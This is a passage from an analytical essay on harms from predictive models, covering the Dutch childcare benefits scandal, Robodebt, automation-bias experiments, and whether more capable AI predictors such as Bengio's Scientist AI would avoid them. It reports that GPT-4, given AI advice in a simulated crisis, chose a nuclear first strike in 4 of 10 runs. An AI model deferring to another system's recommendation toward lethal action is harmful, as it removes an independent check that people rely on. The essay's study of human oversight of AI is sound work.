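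The neighbouring stock in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence has recovered less well. It is still far below the level needed for a commercial fishery, and the government has ruled out reopening one before 2029.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks the details later. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model to choose which claims to check. The model was trained on past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it scored each new claim on how likely it was to contain an error. Officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand and could stop payments during the review. According to Amnesty International, the officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

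One of the model's inputs was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Models of this kind can also lead to results that seem to confirm their own predictions. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 claimants, and 10 percent of each group make mistakes. If officials check half of the first group and a twentieth of the second, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. A model trained on those results without adjusting for the number of checks would rate the first group ten times as risky as the second.

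A high score only gave officials a reason to examine a claim, but the recovery rules could make the outcome ruinous. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of childcare costs, the tax authority treated them as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, a family has childcare costs of €13,000, of which the benefit covers €12,000 and the parents owe €1,000. If they could prove that they had paid only €700 of their share, the authority would reclaim all €12,000, whereas under a proportional rule they would repay about €277. Officials also refused an ordinary payment plan to parents they decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

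Fraud investigators, not the model, selected some of the victims. They sometimes suspected a whole childminding agency and stopped the benefits of everyone who used it. In 2014 they did this to more than 200 families at one agency.

The rules were the main cause of the harm, judging by what a better model or a better rule would have changed. A perfectly accurate model would still have sent officials to parents with small gaps in their paperwork, and might have found more of them. A proportional rule would have made most errors, by parents or by the model, easy to correct. The model itself contributed by exposing people without Dutch nationality to those rules more often.

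The official inquiries mostly blamed people. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had passed such a strict law, and the administrative courts that had upheld it. The government resigned the next month. A wider parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that all branches of the state had failed, and that a similar failure could happen again.

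Correction was slow because each institution treated another's decision as settled. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the handling of the 2014 case, but the highest administrative court kept to the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt was simpler, since it only estimated what a person had earned in the past and used no learned model or forecast. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The scheme compared the yearly figure with what the person had reported to the benefits agency. If the two seemed to differ and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, it could divide the yearly income evenly among the fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

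Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to anyone who earns up to $100, and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | Out of work | In work |
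|---|---|---|
| Real income | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | $50 | $50 |

The averaged figures imply that she should have received $50 instead of $500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, so she appears to owe 13 × $450, or $5,850, when she actually owes nothing. The same calculation would entitle her to $50 in each fortnight she worked, but she made no claim then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

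Averaging is accurate for people with steady incomes. But people claim unemployment benefit because their income has stopped or changed, so the agency was using the method on the people for whom it was least likely to be accurate. A test on the whole working population could have made the method look quite accurate.

Employers' records showed what recipients had actually earned, and officials had previously used their legal powers to request them. Under Robodebt, officials largely stopped doing this, and recipients had to find payslips that could be several years old. The change saved the Australian government money, but it also meant that the government no longer collected the evidence that would have exposed its errors. Google's errors had come to light because health officials kept collecting doctors' reports.

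The government also had early warnings about this scheme. The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not comply with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so it never had to defend the method before a court whose ruling would have bound it in other cases. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, just before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

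By then the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and blamed ministers and senior officials. It was right not to treat the arithmetic as a technical failure. A correct estimate would have prevented the false debts, but so would a rule requiring officials to obtain payslips before demanding money, which had been close to normal practice until 2015.

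### What repayment restored

The Australian government refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2021 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million, less than A$300 for each person who had paid. Lawyers reopened the case after the royal commission revealed how much officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Divided equally among 433,000 people, that would be about A$1,100 each.

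The Dutch payments are much larger per person. Parents whom the authorities recognise as victims receive at least €30,000, and their children receive up to €10,000 each. The state has also taken over or cancelled many of the parents' debts. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by late 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000. Many were still waiting for a decision on losses above the standard sum, and for them the compensation process has lasted longer than the original dispute.

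Refunds restored people's bank balances but did less for those who had already lost a home, a job or a good credit record because of the demand, since those losses came from not having the money at the time. Compensation can cover some of them if the person can show what would have happened without the demand, but that is hard to prove ten years later.

No payment could make up for some of the harm. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The commission was confident that there were other such deaths, but it could not establish how many. People often cite government records showing that 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a letter from the scheme. That count does not show that the scheme caused any of the deaths, because many of the recipients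 would have died in those years anyway. Suicide also rarely has a single cause. The evidence supports the conclusion that the scheme contributed to some deaths, but it does not show how many.

Dutch courts removed well over a thousand children from families affected by the scandal, according to Statistics Netherlands. In 2022 the agency compared these families with others in similar circumstances and found no sign that the scandal had made removal more likely on average. Many of the families had been poor or in difficulty before the tax authority wrote to them. The average does not rule out individual cases, and some parents say that debt led them to lose their home and then their children. A later refund does not settle where these children should live, because a child who has spent years with a foster family may have become attached to it.

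Both governments could have kept most of this harm reversible by suspending collection until an official had checked the disputed debt against direct evidence. If the debt was real, the state would have lost only some months of interest. Fisheries ministers had a similar but harder option in 1989. Cutting the quota to 125,000 tonnes would have put people out of work at once, but if the scientists had turned out to be too pessimistic, fishermen could have caught the remaining cod later.

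## Whether the record applies to more capable AI predictors

The models in these cases were crude by present standards. A more capable AI predictor should make fewer mistakes and could report how likely it is to be wrong. Whether it would do less harm depends on how carefully people check it and how much they use it for.

### How a better model can do more harm

Suppose a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and its users catch 90 percent of the errors. If every uncaught error does harm, 1 percent of the model's outputs are harmful. A better model is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 20 percent of its errors. The harmful share is now 1.6 percent, although the model makes a fifth as many mistakes. Its users would have to catch half of the errors to bring the share back to 1 percent.

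People also tend to give a better model more work. If the first model handles 1,000 decisions a month and the second handles 10,000, the number of harmful errors rises from 10 to 160.

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better model. Suppose each check costs $10 and each uncaught error costs $200. If the worse model makes ten errors per 100 outputs, checking every output costs $1,000 and catches nine of them, which saves $1,800. If the better model makes two errors per 100 outputs, the same checks would catch an average of 1.8 and save only $360, so its owner should stop checking. The owner would then lose $400 to errors, compared with a total of $1,200 for the worse model's checks and its one uncaught error.

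This reasoning fails when errors occur together, as they did in the mortgage ratings. A check can then reveal a fault that affects thousands of outputs, as doctors' reports did for Google Flu Trends. An owner who counts only the errors caught in ordinary years leaves out most of the benefit of checking.

Use of AI predictors can grow quickly, as it has in military targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American unit in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting aid, matched a cell from the Iraq war that had needed over 2,000 support staff. Such aids have since helped the United States attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026 argues that they increase the scale and speed of attacks. Unless armies use some of the time they save to check targets, fewer people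 will be able to notice a wrong one.

### What experiments on automation bias found

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao tested a similar idea in a situation like Petrov's. In the experiment, which was for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators and had under two minutes to decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system.

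In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the supposed AI gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4 percent launched (11 of 35), compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI (3 of 34) and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the AI fail once (4 of 44). These groups were small, and most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so people may follow any confident adviser, not just an AI. Still, seeing one failure seems to have restored people's caution, and Tao recommends showing operators simulated failures in training.

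Using a second AI model as the check may not help. Tao gave the same task to the language model GPT-4, which launched in 4 of 10 runs with the AI advice and never launched without it.

AI can also mislead doctors who know about its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the sound advice on the other three cases helped both groups equally, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large. About 70 percent of participants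 chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

In the trial described in KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), doctors given flawed AI advice did worse than a comparison group given error-free AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether a flawed AI is worse than none. KAUST mistakenly describes the comparison group as unassisted. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, involved 60 doctors with AI training, and KAUST reports an improvement of 27.5 points.

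*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) also reports a benefit. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3 percent without one. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error 55.8 percent of the time. When the researchers ran the assistant but hid its output from the doctors, the figure was still 38.8 percent. The doctors would therefore have made many of the same mistakes unaided, and the remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance. The paper lists the assistant's maker as an author affiliation, which is a reason for some caution about the benefit.

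Advice that is often wrong can still help on average. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at every error rate, the AI would help overall as long as it was right more than about 26 percent of the time. Even then, the errors could do serious harm if they all fell on the same patients or in the same week.

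### When people ignore good advice

Some experiments found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close copy of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants were strongly averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the advice reduced this aversion. Some reports from the war in Gaza suggested that operators approved targets from Israel's Lavender system within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

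Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 young members of the public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the public changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. They may have rejected some of it because they were confident in their first answer, rather than because they distrusted the AI.

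Ignoring a correct prediction can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

When people reject a model's good advice, they also give institutions a reason to remove the human check. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. A hospital could reasonably conclude from these averages that review by doctors makes an accurate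 model worse, but it could not learn from them who would notice a fault that the model repeated across thousands of patients. Medical Economics also reports signs of lost skill among endoscopists who had used AI, so doctors may become less able to notice such a fault.

### How far checking falls

The example of the better model can be tested against real behaviour in experiments. In a mammography study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly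 of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but accepted half of them.

The table applies these results to a model that is wrong 2 percent of the time. The military figures come from Kahn and colleagues' adjusted estimates for rounds in which the AI was wrong.

| Who received the advice | Wrong advice resisted | Harmful share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 1.6% |
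| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 1.1% |
| Mostly nurses, with short written cases | 50% | 1.0% |
| Young adults identifying aircraft | 82% | 0.4% |
| West Point cadets identifying aircraft | 92% | 0.2% |

In the example, 1 percent of the worse model's outputs did harm, so the better model would do more harm than the worse one if radiologists checked it and much less if cadets did. The two groups can't be ranked fairly because their tasks are too different. Anyone could check the aircraft against a printed guide, whereas a radiologist has only an ambiguous image. The comparison suggests that people check better when they can see the evidence for themselves.

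These experiments also contained far more errors than a good predictor would make in ordinary use. Nobody has run this kind of experiment with staff who have seen years of correct answers and may have stopped expecting errors. Real stakes might make people more careful than they are in a survey, but real work also brings fatigue and time pressure.

### Whether stated uncertainty would have prevented past failures

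A good reason not to apply the record to newer systems is that most of the old models gave a single answer with no estimate of its uncertainty. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would average over all plausible theories and report a probability. The table gives a judgement of whether that would have helped in the main cases.

| Case | What the model left out | Would averaging have helped? |
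|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Sunlight reflected off high clouds | Only if it had allowed for this or for unknown causes |
| Mortgage CDOs, 2008 | Doubt about how closely defaults move together | Probably, if every agency had done it |
| Google Flu Trends | Searches by healthy people | Probably, but adding official figures was simpler |
| Zillow | Doubt about future prices, and which owners would accept | Partly, unless managers raised the offers anyway |
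| Grand Forks, 1997 | River heights at flows nobody had measured there | Partly, if the city had planned for the whole range |
| Northern cod | A more efficient fishing fleet | Probably before 1989, but little afterwards |
| Robodebt | When in the year people earned their money | Only if officials had acted on it |

The credit models are the clearest case in favour. Take again the pool of loans with a 5 percent default rate. The yearly chance that more than half of them default is about 1 in 10 million if the correlation is 0.1, 1 in 750 if it is 0.3 and 1 in 60 if it is 0.6. A modeller who thinks the three values equally likely reports the average of these probabilities, about 1 in 170. That is more than four times as high as the 1 in 750 reported by a modeller who settles on 0.3. Over nine-tenths of the average comes from the 0.6 case, so a modeller could have reported the higher risk by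 giving that case a reasonable weight, without knowing the true correlation. But a single cautious agency might have lost its customers to the others.

For the cod, the review panel's five estimates of fishing mortality in 1988 ranged from 0.34 to 0.57, depending on which years of catch rates it used. The average of these estimates is 0.44, close to the minimum of 0.45 that Harris adopted and far above the 0.34 from the longest record. Scientists would still have had to suspect that the early years were misleading, and they did not until the late 1980s. After 1989 they had a much better estimate, but the minister set a higher quota than it implied.

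Averaging helps much less when the true explanation is missing. Suppose the Soviet software had included only two explanations, missiles and random sensor noise. An attack comes on one night in a million, and noise produces a false detection on one night in 1,000. The software treats false detections as independent, so it calculates the chance of five in one night as one in a million billion. Five detections then make an attack a billion times as likely as noise, and the averaged forecast puts the probability of war close to 100%.

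A third possible explanation is an unknown fault that produces several false launches together on one night in 1,000. Including it lowers the probability of an attack to about 0.1 percent. If the fault occurs on only one night in a million, the probability is 50 percent. The designers had little basis for choosing between these fault rates, because the system had not yet been through an autumn equinox in full service. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that a trained predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions, and they compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions.

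A more general system might have identified the missing explanation, reflected sunlight, which the 1983 software had no means of suggesting. The 2026 design includes an "Explainer", a component that proposes explanations for the predictor to evaluate, and one trained on optics and astronomy could have proposed this explanation. That is an advantage, but nobody can be sure in advance that such a system will produce the right explanation.

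Under Robodebt, a yearly income of $26,000 could have come from steady work all year or from six months of work at twice the pay. An estimate averaged over these possibilities would have shown that the debt could be anywhere from nothing to several thousand dollars. But the scheme went ahead against legal advice, so a wide range might not have stopped it either.

Stated uncertainty also helps only if readers respond to it. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that their adviser had been extensively tested and others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with the tested adviser and 4.6 percent with the one still being tested, while the rates for the public hardly differed, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when an AI aid suggested the correct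 diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it did not, but their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy. Training readers may therefore matter as much as giving them accurate probabilities. An automatic rule, such as a minimum standard for a AAA rating, would at least apply a cautious figure without anyone having to interpret it.

### Which past harms the LawZero argument covers

The theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a predictor whose many errors fit together into serious harm. It does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. A past harm would be of the kind it covers only if the harm required many wrong predictions and if an ideal average over theories, using the same data, would have avoided them.

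The 1983 alarm differs from the other cases because one false report could have been enough to cause a disaster. The models at Google and Zillow made ordinary errors that later data exposed. In the Dutch and Australian welfare cases, people chose the rules that imposed debts based on weak evidence.

The mortgage ratings and the cod estimates are harder to classify. In both, many errors were in the same direction for years, and some of the evidence against them was available at the time. They resemble the coordinated errors that the theorem is about, except that no model had the result as a goal. One poor assumption about correlation made thousands of securities look safer than they were, and one mistaken belief about fishing boats inflated the cod estimate year after year.

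This is a problem for the argument that dangerous predictors are rare. If thousands of answers depend on one assumption, as they did here, dangerous predictors could be much more common than Bengio and colleagues expect. Researchers who search trained networks for dangerous ones, as the paper suggests, could start with assumptions that many answers share.

The paper also offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt the theorem. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal average, and it is then safe if that average predicts the relevant dangers. This argument requires no claim about how rare dangerous predictors are, but it leaves open whether the data show the danger. Several of the old models failed because their data did not. The past cases therefore cannot confirm or refute the LawZero argument, and even if it is correct, applying it would have prevented few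 of them.

### What is missing from the record

People remember these cases because something went wrong, while few people outside Grand Forks have heard of the accurate forecast of its 1979 flood. If ten disasters came from 1,000 trusted models, the failure rate was 1 percent, but if they came from a million models, it was 1 in 100,000. Nobody has counted the models, so the cases are much better evidence of how predictions cause harm than of how often they do.

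Many failures are missing from the record too. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest that researchers know little about harm from forecasts because organisations make forecasts in private, and because the harm is often spread across so many people that no one has enough reason to complain. The well-documented cases mostly led to an inquiry, a lawsuit or a report to shareholders. Investigators in such cases look for people to hold responsible, so the record may exaggerate the part that managers and officials played.

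The record of nuclear alarms has a further bias. Suppose a country has five serious false alarms. It would get through all five without a war 95 percent of the time if each had a 1 percent chance of causing one, but only 3 percent of the time if each had a 50 percent chance. But if a war would leave nobody to write its history, every historian will find five near-misses, whichever figure is true. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can learn from their own survival. Evidence about how the warning systems worked, such as Podvig's account of the Soviet launch procedure, is less affected by this bias than a count of alarms that ended well.

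None of these systems had general ability. A fault in a credit model could not affect an estimate of influenza or a flood forecast, because different people had built the models separately, each for one purpose. If banks, hospitals and weather services all came to rely on the same general predictor, one fault could affect them all. They would also find it harder to get a second opinion that did not come from the same system.

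People will probably use more capable predictors for questions that the old models could not attempt, such as how a new policy will affect a country over 20 years. A better model may well answer them more accurately than any expert. But people could act on a wrong 20-year forecast for most of that time before anyone could measure the error, whereas Google's errors came to light within weeks and Zillow's within months.
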